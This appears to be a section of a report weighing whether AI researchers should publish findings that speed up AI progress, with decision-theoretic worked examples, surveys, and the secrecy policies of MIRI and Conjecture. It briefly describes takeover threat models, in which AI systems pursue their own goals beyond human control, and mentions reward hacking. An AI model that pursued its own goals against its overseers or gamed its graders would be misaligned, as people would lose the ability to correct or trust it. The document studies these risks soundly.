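Aschenbrenner's 2020 model supports acceleration. He suggests that humanity is in a "time of perils", advanced enough to build weapons that could destroy it but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth can shorten this period and improve the chance of long-term survival, even if it raises near-term danger. Delay is better only if the near-term danger it avoids is greater than the danger added by prolonging the period.

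That argument is weaker for a paper that accelerates AI than for growth in general. A ten-day speed-up in AI makes the world only slightly richer, and the extra wealth reduces the danger only if people spend it on safety in time.

### Christiano's calculation

In 2023 Paul Christiano asked whether speeding up AI now might slow its progress later. His example was AI agents, which use a language model to carry out a task in several steps. Developers were spending billions on larger models, and he thought they might be spending only millions on agents. If agents turned out to matter, investment would rise sharply and developers would quickly make the easy improvements. Finding some of these early would speed up AI at the time but leave fewer to find later.

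Suppose each day gained now costs developers c days of progress later. The world loses one day of preparation now and gets back c days. If each of those later days is worth r of today's days, then:

**v = cr − 1**

Christiano guessed that c was 0.5 and r was 2, which makes v zero. He was sympathetic to values of c from 0 to 0.9. With r at 2, v ranges from −1 to +0.8 across those values. The worked example uses these two endpoints.

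He thought later days were worth more for two reasons. He expected safety research to grow rapidly as AI became dangerous, and researchers to be able to study systems more like the ones they were worried about. He also thought governments responded mainly to what AI could already do. He guessed a factor of two, but thought the true figure could often be much higher.

Christiano added that this argument can't support acceleration in general, because c must average zero across all kinds of progress. If everything came a day sooner, advanced AI would arrive a day sooner, and nobody would get any of that day back. When c is zero, v is −1 whatever the value of r. If c is positive for neglected work, it must be negative for some other kind. He thought c was probably positive for software and well below zero for computer hardware.

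The formula includes only preparation time, so anyone who gives weight to the earlier benefits in Bostrom's models has to add them to v. If the team has already subtracted the c days when estimating s, it should leave them out of v to avoid counting them twice.

Christiano also argued that agents were a relatively safe way to build powerful AI, because people could follow the individual steps and each step needed a less capable model. Taking this into account, he tentatively guessed that better agents were good on balance, but he strongly discouraged people from speeding them up as a way to improve safety.

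### What has changed since 2023

Agents are no longer neglected. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes their role in AI engineering as crucial and as a possible early stage of AI speeding up its own development. If developers are already investing heavily in agents, a new improvement leaves them less slack to use up later, so c is probably lower than it was.

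The value of r may have fallen too. If the dangerous period is only a year or two away, a day now is worth nearly as much as a day later. With c at 0.3 and r at 1.2, for example, v is −0.64.

One of Christiano's safety arguments also looks weaker. In 2023 he thought agents could become as useful as people before there were serious problems with reward hacking, where a system earns high scores without doing what its designers wanted. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarises an interview in which he says that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help only for the next few generations of models. He thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence.

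In November 2026 Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, began the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and make the decisions that humans make today, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military. According to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), Christiano also wants labs to stop working on algorithms immediately.

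In his interview with Patel, Christiano says the labs should pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence while it was rapidly improving, and the labs could then no longer slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. He gives a one-in-three chance that, unless development slows, a superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government will exist within a year. He puts the chance of a takeover lower, at 10%, because an AI system could have the ability and not use it.

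Christiano now wants labs to stop producing the kind of algorithmic finding that the team in the worked example has. Anyone who cites his 2023 calculation to show that acceleration is roughly neutral should also mention his current view.

### Who wants faster or slower progress

Several lab leaders also want to slow down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September 2026. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed the call. Amodei opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

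Lab leaders have commercial reasons to want rules that also bind their rivals, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture". But in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had already asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development.

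These proposals are mostly for slowing everyone down together. A lab leader can support that and still think it a mistake for one company to slow down alone. Amodei's 60 to 90 days would also come at a particular stage, which fits Christiano's view that some days are worth more than others.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go much further. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban on advanced AI that would cover research into better algorithms. They think disaster is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence, so for them v is strongly negative.

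Many supporters of faster progress want their own country to win. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's claim that whoever wins in AI "wins" and Mark Zuckerberg's call for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". They argue in response that a country that races could lose to its rival, set off a war or lose control of the AI itself. A race could push countries to automate military decisions and make them more willing to strike first for fear of falling behind. They also don't think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence.

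Rendall and colleagues acknowledge counterarguments. Rapid growth might ease conflicts over scarce resources, and advanced AI could help countries monitor arms control agreements. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence, which would give countries less reason to fear a rival's lead in AI.

### Disputed or unknown

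Disagreement between experts doesn't by itself make the sign unknown. One way to check whether it is unknown is to ask each expert for the inputs behind their view: whose lives count, how risky advanced AI will be when it arrives, how quickly safety work is reducing that risk, and how much of a day gained now the world will get back later. The answers should be ranges, ideally collected before anyone calculates v, so that nobody picks a range to fit a conclusion.

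Suppose three people accept Bostrom's basic model and agree that safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, so the threshold is 19%. The first puts the risk on arrival at 5–10%, and the second puts it at 40–60%. The first therefore concludes that faster progress would be better, and the second that it would be worse. The third thinks anything from 5% to 60% is reasonable and can't justify favouring one part of the range, so she can't tell whether faster progress would be better or worse.

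Some disagreements about whether faster AI progress would be better or worse come from different values, so more evidence about AI won't settle them. For example, someone who counts only existing people and someone who counts all generations equally may reach opposite conclusions from the same estimate of risk.

An outsider who listens to both sides may find one more convincing, and can express that as a probability that faster progress would be better. In the worked example, publishing is the better choice if that probability is above one third. Someone who considers anything from 0.4 to 0.7 reasonable can therefore decide to publish without knowing whether faster progress would be better or worse. The decision is harder for someone whose range is 0.2 to 0.6, because it includes values on both sides of one third.

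### How the sign varies by type of work and recipient

Some disagreements disappear once people say which kind of progress they mean. The table applies Christiano's formula to several kinds of progress, with r = 2. He gave no figure for hardware, so the −0.5 is only an illustrative negative value.

| Kind of progress | c | v |
|---|---|---|
| Computer hardware | −0.5 | −2 |
| All progress, on average | 0 | −1 |
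| Agent design, Christiano's guess in 2023 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Agent design, the top of his range | 0.9 | +0.8 |

If labs already invest heavily in cheap ways to test design changes, like the team's method, c is probably low and, on this argument, v is between −1 and 0. A similar gain in a neglected area could have a positive v.

Openness about other things can be good whether v is positive or negative. In 2017, Bostrom thought that sharing safety methods, or being open about a project's goals, was plausibly good for existing people and for future generations. He was much less sure about sharing source code and scientific findings, and possibly about openness on capabilities.

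Whether faster progress is better also depends on who uses the finding. A lab that is ahead and willing to slow down might use it to gain time for safety work, while a close follower might use it to force the leader to hurry. People who want America to speed up and its rivals to slow down cannot achieve that by publishing openly, because both can read the paper.

Sharing a finding privately may not keep it from rivals. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) reports Christiano's warning that foreign adversaries could steal the leading companies' algorithmic breakthroughs because the companies' security is so poor. If the team gives its method to one careful lab with weak security, it should estimate v as if the lab's rivals might get the method too.

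## Publishing by default

A researcher who can't tell whether faster AI progress is good or bad may leave that question out of the decision and publish unless there is specific evidence of some other harm. For example, they might withhold a finding that makes a certain type of fraud easier if there is some reason to think people would commit it.

This means dropping s × v from the formula and looking only at B. The team in the worked example has a direct benefit of 4, so it publishes. It would also publish if the speed-up were 100 days instead of ten, because s is not in the rule.

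The Montréal Declaration for Responsible AI, a 2018 statement of principles that Whittlestone and Ovadya discuss, comes close to making publication the default. One of its principles is that AI research should remain open and accessible to all. Another allows restrictions when misuse "endangers public health or safety and has a high probability of occurrence". Faster AI progress isn't misuse, and someone who doesn't know whether it is good or bad can't call harm from it highly probable.

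There are two main arguments for publishing by default. One is that the possible good and harm from faster AI progress cancel out, which leaves only the direct benefit of publishing. The other is that openness has long been the default in science, so anyone who wants to keep a finding secret has to justify it.

### Whether the good and harm cancel out

If the expected value of v is zero, then the expected value of s × v is also zero, however large s is, and the paper is worth B. The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption that v has an expected value of zero still needs justification.

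In the worked example, publishing is worth 3 if the good and bad cases are equally likely. The two cases nearly cancel, so publishing by default gives the right answer, and it continues to do so until p, the probability of the good case, falls to one third. At p = 0.2, acceleration has an expected value of −6.4, so publishing is worth −2.4, but a team that follows the rule still publishes.

The size of the speed-up also matters, because it multiplies any error from treating v as zero. The table gives the expected value of publishing for the three speed-ups used earlier, with B held at 4.

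| Speed-up | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 2.7 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| 10 days | −2.4 | 3 | 6.6 |
| 50 days | −28 | −1 | 17 |

Someone who drops the acceleration term puts a 4 in every cell and so always publishes. Always publishing does no harm in the top row, but in the bottom row it leads to a small expected loss, even for a team that considers the good and bad cases equally likely. The cancelling argument is therefore safest for papers that barely affect the pace of AI, and few people worry about those papers.

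Equal probabilities also give an average of zero only if the good and bad cases are equally large. Suppose the team still thinks the two are equally likely, but puts the bad case at −5 a day because it fears a catastrophe. The average v is then −2.1, and publishing is worth −17.

A researcher who considers any p from 0.2 to 0.6 reasonable gets values for publishing from −2.4 to +4.8. She has no grounds for picking the p that makes the acceleration term zero, unless she accepts the contested principle that ignorance itself justifies equal probabilities. Giving acceleration an expected value of zero is a fairly strong claim, since it means that the possible gains and losses balance.

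Even when the two cases cancel, the argument only gives a reason to decide by the direct effects. It favours publishing when B is positive, which is usually true of a paper that helps safety researchers or users. But if a trick's only use is to make training cheaper, B may be close to zero, and then the argument gives no reason to publish or withhold it.

An author who leaves acceleration out of the harms of publishing also has to leave better models and earlier medical advances out of the benefits. This is easy to overlook because much of what people call the benefit of publishing is acceleration. Whittlestone and Ovadya give two main reasons for valuing openness: it spreads the benefits of research widely, and it enables scientific progress by letting researchers build on one another's work. In AI, the two sides disagree about whether faster progress is good.

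### The presumption for openness

In 1942, the sociologist Robert Merton listed the open sharing of findings as one of the norms of science. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) builds on Merton's work to propose norms for safety research. Researchers would release their code, data, trained models and evaluation methods before publication, with exceptions only for documented information hazards.

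Under Navaie's code, a team that wants to withhold something has to satisfy a review committee on five points:

- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
- how plausible and how large the harm is
- whether redaction or controlled access would reduce it
- how much the team will disclose
- when someone will reconsider the restriction

If any of the five points is missing, the committee has a reason to refuse. The team in the worked example would struggle with the first point, because it worries that ordinary labs will use the method as intended, and with the second, because its estimate of the harm ranges from a loss of 10 to a gain of 8. The committee would probably refuse the restriction.

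Navaie wrote the code for research that claims to advance alignment, where outsiders need the evidence to check safety claims. The code also separates evidence from capability, which Navaie compares to how drug companies publish trial protocols and side-effect data but keep their synthesis routes secret. A way to find better model designs with little compute is more like a synthesis route than a trial result, so the code's main reason for openness applies to it only weakly.

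Other statements of the presumption also allow exceptions. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) asks organisations to share what they learn as far as possible, but allows limits on sharing hazardous information. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) counts "capability keys" as potentially hazardous information because they bring out unexpected abilities in a model with little extra computing power. Someone can therefore favour openness in general and still see a gain in general capability as a possible harm. Participants in the workshop behind *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) could not settle whether openness should be a compulsory baseline or depend on the harm it might do.

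Whether the presumption in favor of publishing should cover acceleration depends on why scientists hold it. When a chemist publishes a new catalyst, chemistry advances a little sooner, and hardly anyone thinks that is bad on balance, so nobody has to defend the speed-up. But people disagree about whether faster AI progress is good, and relying on the presumption to dismiss worries about acceleration takes for granted that it is good, or at least harmless.

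A defender of the presumption can answer that people have often feared new technologies that turned out well. This is reasonable evidence, and Bostrom used a similar extrapolation for the short and medium term, but it belongs in the estimate of p. If it raises someone's estimate from 0.3 to 0.4, she should publish the team's paper, and she can explain that decision without having to leave acceleration out of it.

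A better defence of publishing by default is that people abuse secrecy. Whittlestone and Ovadya worry that labs could use the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves, and that less openness could give a few wealthy groups and nations disproportionate control over AI. Acceleration would be an even more convenient excuse, because every capability finding speeds something up. If a company could withhold any finding that might do harm by speeding up AI, it could justify withholding nearly everything of commercial value as caution.

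That is a good reason to make anyone who withholds a finding write down s and a range for p, and show both to someone with no stake in the secret. It applies most strongly to a company that would keep using the finding itself, and much less to a university group that gains nothing by keeping quiet. It doesn't show that publishing would be better in either case.

Navaie argues that anyone who claims an AI system is safe should bear a heavy burden of proof, because some failures would be irreversible. Publication is usually irreversible too, so someone who accepts this reasoning for AI systems needs a reason not to apply it to papers that bring more powerful systems closer.

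### What carries over from computer security

Many arguments for publishing risky AI research come from computer security, where researchers routinely publish flaws in software. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace the idea to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works. An attacker may find a flaw even if it is kept secret. Publishing the flaw pushes the maker to fix it and teaches other designers what to avoid.

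Security researchers, however, commonly tell the software's maker privately first, then publish after a delay that allows time for a fix. Hall and colleagues stress that the approach doesn't require anyone to disclose every detail.

AI researchers borrowed these arguments after OpenAI held back GPT-2. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, and published it, arguing that malicious people could easily build their own and that defenders needed to study the threat. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and released their version to show that partial publication was futile.

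In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe examine whether the comparison holds. They argue that disclosing software flaws often helps defenders because software is easy to fix. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret protects users less than it seems to.

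These features are less common elsewhere. In 2003 a researcher with a background in computer security published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in each building.

Shevlane and Dafoe think many misuses of AI resemble the locks more than the software, because they exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. This works because people recognise one another by voice, a useful habit that nobody can patch. Software that detects fake voices might help, but using it could mean monitoring private calls, and attackers can train their systems to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer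 security. They based this on comparing fields and did not measure the effects of particular papers.

Some AI papers still fit the security model well. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) describes a way to identify people in a dataset of interviews. It justifies publication by saying that motivated attackers could plausibly find the method themselves, and that other researchers need to know about it to develop defences. The paper leaves out the code and any steps that would make the attack easy to copy. The researcher also reported the problem to Anthropic, which maintains the dataset and can act on it.

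When the risk is faster AI progress, the team has nobody to warn and nothing to patch. The closest equivalents to a defence are safety research and better institutions, and faster progress leaves less time for both. The team also can't separate attackers from defenders, because the labs that would use its method to build more capable models are often the ones doing safety research.

Shevlane and Dafoe leave out structural risks, such as military instability and unemployment, and most of the benefits of science. Because of these omissions, neither their conclusion about misuse nor the success of disclosure in computer security is evidence about whether acceleration is good or bad.

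Some of their ideas still help in estimating how a paper affects the pace of AI. They point out that publication most helps those who are capable enough to use a finding but not to discover it, a range they call the "Goldilocks zone". For misuse, that range can include fairly unskilled criminals if researchers release a working tool. For acceleration, it is more likely to include labs that have the computing power to train large models but are somewhat behind in research. Besides estimating s, an author should therefore check whether a paper would bring the followers closer to the leader.

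Shevlane and Dafoe also recommend judging a line of research instead of a single paper. Some people objected to the partial release of GPT-2 because its text was hard to steer, which seemed to make it useless for organised disinformation, but other researchers soon began to fix that weakness. Similarly, if the team's method saves labs 1% of their time now but could save 5% after some obvious improvements, an estimate based on the first version would be too low.

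Their most demanding suggestion is to ignore the possibility that someone else will publish the same thing, and to ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" For one paper, this would exaggerate the speed-up, because the time others would take to rediscover the result limits s. But publishing by default is a rule for everyone, so its defenders can't judge it by the effect of one paper that others would soon have matched.

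### What researchers think about openness

Surveys can show how far AI researchers accept the presumption, though most of those on publication are several years old.

In March 2019, shortly after the GPT-2 announcement, OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a group of companies and non-profit organisations, held a dinner to discuss publication. *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* (Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley) describes how the guests acted as the review panel of an imaginary company and decided whether to publish advances such as a breakthrough in generating video. An informal poll of 20 researchers afterwards found sizeable groups in favour of each of three positions: openness in almost all cases, review before publication, and sharing within trusted groups. They did agree that if the field restricted openness, it should use common standards rather than leave each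 organisation to design its own.

A much larger survey that autumn, published in 2021, covered 524 researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main AI conferences. Most thought institutions should review research for potential harms before publishing it.

For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 experts from AI labs, universities and civil society in spring 2023 what labs trying to build AGI should do. Of the 51 who replied, 98% agreed that these labs should conduct an internal review before publishing research. Schuett and colleagues chose the experts for their knowledge of AGI safety and governance, so the figure can't show that support had grown among AI researchers in general. Respondents who wanted a review may also have wanted nearly every paper to pass it.

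The largest recent survey asked about open models instead. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses from mid-2024 to a survey sent to almost 100,000 people who had written AI papers. Most respondents wanted advanced AI models to be open source, a term the survey left undefined. Fewer supported developing AI as quickly as possible, with 29% in favour and four in ten against, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025).

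If more than half of respondents wanted open models and only 29% wanted the fastest possible development, at least a fifth wanted openness but not maximum speed. Support for openness is therefore poor evidence that researchers think faster progress is good. They may value openness because it lets universities take part or limits the power of large companies. A majority also thought that industry had too much influence over research priorities.

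*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports a 2023 survey with a more useful question about speed for estimating v. The survey asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change in speed affected all projects equally. About 38% chose faster progress, 35% slower, and 27% the current speed.

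The share of respondents who hold a view isn't the probability that the view is right. Of the respondents who didn't prefer the current speed, 53% wanted faster progress. Setting p to 0.53 would make publishing the team's paper worth about 3.5, but only 15% of the people invited took part, and those who build AI for a living may be inclined to think well of it. The respondents also answered before this year's calls for a slowdown from inside the leading labs. None of these surveys included a question about whether researchers should publish a finding whose main effect is to speed up AI.

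## Withholding by default

A researcher who can't tell whether faster AI progress is good or bad may decide to withhold a finding until someone shows that releasing it is safe. The researcher can usually still publish later, but can't take a paper back once it is out. In the worked example, the team would withhold its method because publishing might lead to an outcome of −6.

People who defend this default often appeal to the precautionary principle, an idea from environmental law. Its weaker versions don't require the team to withhold anything.

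### Weak and strong precaution

The best-known weak version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to delay cost-effective measures against threats of "serious or irreversible damage".

Under this principle, a lab can't justify publishing on the grounds that nobody has proved acceleration harmful. But the principle requires only cost-effective measures, so someone still has to compare the harm withholding would prevent with the benefits it would forgo. A team that did this and put the probability that acceleration is good above one third could publish without breaching the principle.

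The UN General Assembly's *World Charter for Nature* (1982) is much stricter. Anyone proposing an activity that is likely to pose a significant risk to nature must show that the expected benefits outweigh the potential damage. If people don't fully understand the potential adverse effects, the activity "should not proceed". Nobody fully understands the effects of faster AI progress, so a team that applied this standard would withhold its paper even if it expected those effects to be good, as would almost anyone else with a capability finding.

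The General Assembly had activities such as farming, forestry and fishing in mind, not research papers. It wanted scientists to spread knowledge of nature "unimpeded by restrictions of any kind".

SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) records a version of the principle that 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others agreed on at a meeting in the United States. They wanted people to take precautions against threats to health or the environment even before scientists fully established cause and effect, with the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. This reverses Navaie's code, under which a team has to justify withholding. But a precaution need not be a ban, and delaying the paper or leaving out the method might be enough. The participants also wanted an open and democratic process that included the people affected, which is hard to reconcile with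 a team privately deciding to withhold its finding.

### Two cautious rules

Decision theorists have more exact rules for cautious people who don't want to use probabilities. One is maximin, which means choosing the option with the best worst case. The worst case is −6 for publishing and 0 for withholding, so the team withholds.

Under maximin, the probability of the bad case doesn't affect the decision. Even if the team were 99% sure of the good case, publishing would have an expected value of about 11.8, and the team would still withhold. It would publish only if publishing had a positive value even in the bad case, as it does with a two-day speed-up.

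Another cautious rule is minimax regret. Regret is the gap between the outcome the team gets and the best outcome it could have had in the same circumstances. The team chooses the option whose greatest possible regret is smallest.

| | Regret from publishing | Regret from withholding |
|---|---|---|
| Good case | 0 | 12 |
| Bad case | 6 | 0 |
| Greatest regret | 6 | 12 |

The greatest regret is smaller for publishing, so the team publishes.

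The two rules disagree because they treat missed benefits differently. Under maximin, a team that misses out on 12 has lost nothing, because it still ends up at zero. Under minimax regret, missing out on 12 is twice as bad as losing 6.

Minimax regret can also favour withholding. With a 50-day speed-up, the greatest regret is 46 for publishing and 44 for withholding. If the speed-up stays at ten days but the bad case is −5 a day, the figures are 46 and 12. With two options and two cases, the rule always gives the same answer as treating the cases as equally likely, since both methods compare the possible gain with the possible loss. Anyone who thinks fifty-fifty is an unjustified guess therefore has reason to hesitate before using minimax regret instead.

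Maximin has a less obvious weakness. The example scores withholding as zero in both cases, but the world might be much worse off in one case than in the other. Suppose faster AI is good because advanced AI would help prevent a serious danger the world faces. Withholding might then score −20 in the good case and 0 in the bad case.

| | Publish | Withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Good case | −20 + 12 = −8 | −20 |
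| Bad case | −6 | 0 |
| Worst outcome | −8 | −20 |

Now a team using maximin publishes. The paper makes the same difference as before, so the regrets haven't changed. To use maximin properly, the team has to judge how well the whole world would be doing, which is much harder than judging the effect of one paper.

Maximin becomes useless once the outcomes considered include human extinction. Extinction is possible whether or not the team publishes, so both options have the same worst outcome. One paper can only change the probability of extinction, and maximin doesn't depend on probabilities.

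### Risks on both sides

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) makes a similar objection to strong precaution in general, which he rejects because "it leads in no direction at all". Strict regulation, inaction and everything in between can each create risks, so someone who has to avoid every unproven risk has no acceptable option.

The team in the example can't prove that withholding is harmless. If faster AI would bring medical advances sooner, some patients will die waiting for them. If AI would help prevent a pandemic, a delay leaves people exposed longer. By the standard of the World Charter for Nature, withholding would be as unacceptable as publishing.

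A team that wants the best outcome has reason to justify withholding as well as publishing, because a patient who dies waiting for a treatment is no better off if the delay came from the team's inaction. The argument that only publishing needs a justification, because only publishing is an activity, makes more sense for a regulator who issues permits.

In *Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein does see some merit in treating precaution as insurance. He says it can be sensible to spend money on preventing a small chance of complete disaster, as governments do against terrorism. By withholding, the team gives up 12 in the good case and avoids a loss of 6 in the bad case. If the probability of the good case is 0.2, withholding gives up 2.4 on average and avoids an average loss of 4.8, so it is worthwhile. If that probability is above one third, it isn't. So to use the insurance argument, the team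 still has to estimate the probability it was hoping to avoid estimating.

### Permanent losses and delayed benefits

One reply to Sunstein is that extinction is permanent, while most of the benefits of AI will still be available after a delay. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think humanity could probably survive AI-assisted wars, economic upheaval and misuse, but could not recover from losing control to a superintelligence. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI.

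This makes withholding the cautious choice, but people who die during the delay never receive the delayed benefits. Suppose advanced AI would end nearly all ordinary deaths as soon as it arrived. At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, a ten-day delay would then result in 1.7 million deaths, or about 0.02% of the world's population. Someone who counts only people alive today, and counts each life equally, should accept the delay if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.02 percentage points, or about one chance in 5,000.

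Whether ten days would achieve that depends on how high the risk is. If the risk is 20% and safety work cuts it by 10% a year, ten more days lower it by about 0.06 percentage points, and the delay saves lives overall. If the risk is 5%, the reduction is only about 0.014 points, and the delay causes more deaths than it prevents. The result depends just as much on the assumption about medicine. If advanced AI would prevent only one ordinary death in ten, the delay would be worthwhile in both cases.

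The reply is much stronger for someone who also counts future generations, since extinction would prevent all of their lives.

In either case, the reply supports delaying AI progress, not ending it permanently. When Nate Soares (2018) explained in *2018 Update* why MIRI had decided to keep most of its research secret, he wrote that never building AGI would be a tragedy comparable to AGI wiping out humanity.

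### MIRI's closed research

Under the policy Soares described, MIRI would release a result only after explicitly deciding to, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called this the most extreme reaction yet to worries about openness in AI.

MIRI wanted to develop a basic theory of how to build AI systems that people could understand and direct, but it couldn't tell whether such a theory would also make AI more capable. Soares compared the possibilities to interval arithmetic and probability theory. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds, so that people know how large an error could be. It doesn't make computers faster, and a safety theory like that would be fine to publish. Probability theory can't sort pictures of cats by itself, but it was central to the discovery of modern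 machine learning. If MIRI's theory turned out like that, publishing it might do harm, and it could take years to find out. In the report's terms, MIRI was unsure about s as well as worried about v.

Soares also thought secrecy would help MIRI work faster. Researchers had been holding back from ideas that might be dangerous to share, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. He didn't think outsiders would lose much, because most of the work was too preliminary to be useful to them.

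He expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit people, raise money and get feedback from other scientists, and it would share fewer useful insights with researchers elsewhere. On balance, he still expected the policy to speed up MIRI's research considerably.

Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) quoted Soares as saying that the secret project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He didn't know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. MIRI kept most of its other work private too, though it published some, including a new framework for thinking about agents. By 2023 it was prioritizing policy and public communication over research.

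Secrecy may have had nothing to do with the failure. Ambitious research often fails, and Soares didn't blame the policy. But if the theory was flawed, outside critics might have found the flaw sooner, and nobody outside can check because the work is still secret. It is also hard to say whether the policy prevented any acceleration, since a failed project may have produced little that would have sped up AI progress.

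The policy also made MIRI harder to judge. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a reader complained that MIRI seemed to have withheld most of its work and asked for a list of what it had produced. A MIRI employee confirmed that research had been closed by default, but said this wasn't why MIRI didn't publish complete lists of its outputs and spending. The employee thought a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet, although it produced essentially nothing. The employee singled out MIRI's work on the foundations of agency as a success, and other people had been able to read and build on that work.

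### Secrecy at Conjecture

The AI company Conjecture wrote a policy for findings that would bring AGI closer. It classifies every project as secret, private or public. Staff can discuss a secret project only with named individuals and a private one only with named groups. Any new technical project that might conceivably advance capabilities starts as secret. A private project can become public only if everyone working on it agrees and trusted outsiders strongly support the change.

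Under Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy*, each secret project has a document listing who knows about it and any details that staff may share more widely. Sharing anything else counts as a breach. Anyone who leaks deliberately, including senior managers, loses their job.

Conjecture justified these restrictions with a calculation. If 30 people know a secret and each has a 99% chance of keeping it, the chance that all of them do is 0.99³⁰, or 74%. At 95% each, the chance falls to 21%. The calculation assumes that people leak independently, but it shows how quickly the risk grows as more people know. The team in the worked example allowed a one-in-three chance of a leak, which eight people would reach if each had a 95% chance of keeping the secret.

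A reader of the policy worried that it could cause delays. One coordinator has to help approve who learns each secret, so if that person is busy, a project could finish months late because its members couldn't consult the right colleagues. Conjecture acknowledged that secrecy is emotionally hard on staff who can't talk about their work, and that stressed or isolated people are more likely to leak.

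### Leake's appeal to stop publishing

In 2024 the alignment researcher Tamsin Leake went further than MIRI or Conjecture and urged people to stop publishing ideas and research about AI altogether. Leake said people should share their work privately with trusted alignment researchers or, since there was no good system for this, keep it to themselves.

Leake's main argument is that researchers should publish a finding only if it helps alignment more than capabilities. Far more people work on capabilities, with far more money, so they are better placed to use whatever anyone publishes. Leake also argues that a paper's small effect does not excuse publishing it if that effect is harmful.

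Elsewhere, a forum participant proposed a less demanding test than Leake's, under which a paper should be published if it helps safety more, relative to capabilities, than other research does on average. Suppose the field makes one unit of safety progress for every ten units of capability progress. A paper that adds one unit of safety and five of capability would fail Leake's test but improve the overall ratio. The less demanding test makes sense if the danger depends on whether capability or safety reaches a critical level first.

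Leake has little doubt that acceleration is bad, and MIRI and Conjecture were also trying to avoid it. Anyone who shares their view of v has a reason to copy them, but their decision to withhold isn't evidence that withholding is right for someone who can't tell whether v is positive or negative. That person can still learn from their experience of secrecy.

### What secrecy costs safety research

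One reply to Leake compares how much secrecy would slow capabilities research and safety research. Suppose at least ten times as many people work on capabilities as on safety, and the two groups are equally good at research. If every safety researcher switched to capabilities full time, capabilities would advance at most about 10% faster, and publishing safety research should speed them up by less than that. But if safety researchers stopped publishing, and this slowed their work by half, the world would lose 50% of its safety progress.

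Suppose dangerous AI would arrive in 1,000 days if safety researchers published nothing, and that publishing speeds up capabilities by the full 10%. With publishing, dangerous AI would then arrive after 1,000/1.1, or about 909 days.

| | Days until dangerous AI | Pace of safety work | Days' worth of safety work done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers publish | 909 | 100% | 909 |
| They stop publishing | 1,000 | 50% | 500 |

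Even on this generous estimate of the harm, publishing allows much more safety work. With that estimate, secrecy would be better only if it slowed safety work by less than about 9%. If secrecy does slow safety work by half, publishing would have to double the pace of capability research for secrecy to be better.

However, the 50% is an assumption, and nobody has measured the figure. Soares expected secrecy to speed up MIRI's research. Secrecy could do that for one small group working on an unusual theory without speeding up a whole field, where people depend on one another's tools and results. Sharing within a trusted circle would also hinder research less than publishing nothing, though people outside the circle, including newcomers, would still lose access to the work.

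The 10% limit assumes that progress depends on the number of researchers and that safety researchers are no better than anyone else at finding things that help capabilities. A few unusual findings could make the limit wrong. Another participant cited RLHF, which helped OpenAI turn a text predictor into a widely useful product. The person who calculated the limit was sceptical of this example and pointed to a post by Christiano on the subject.

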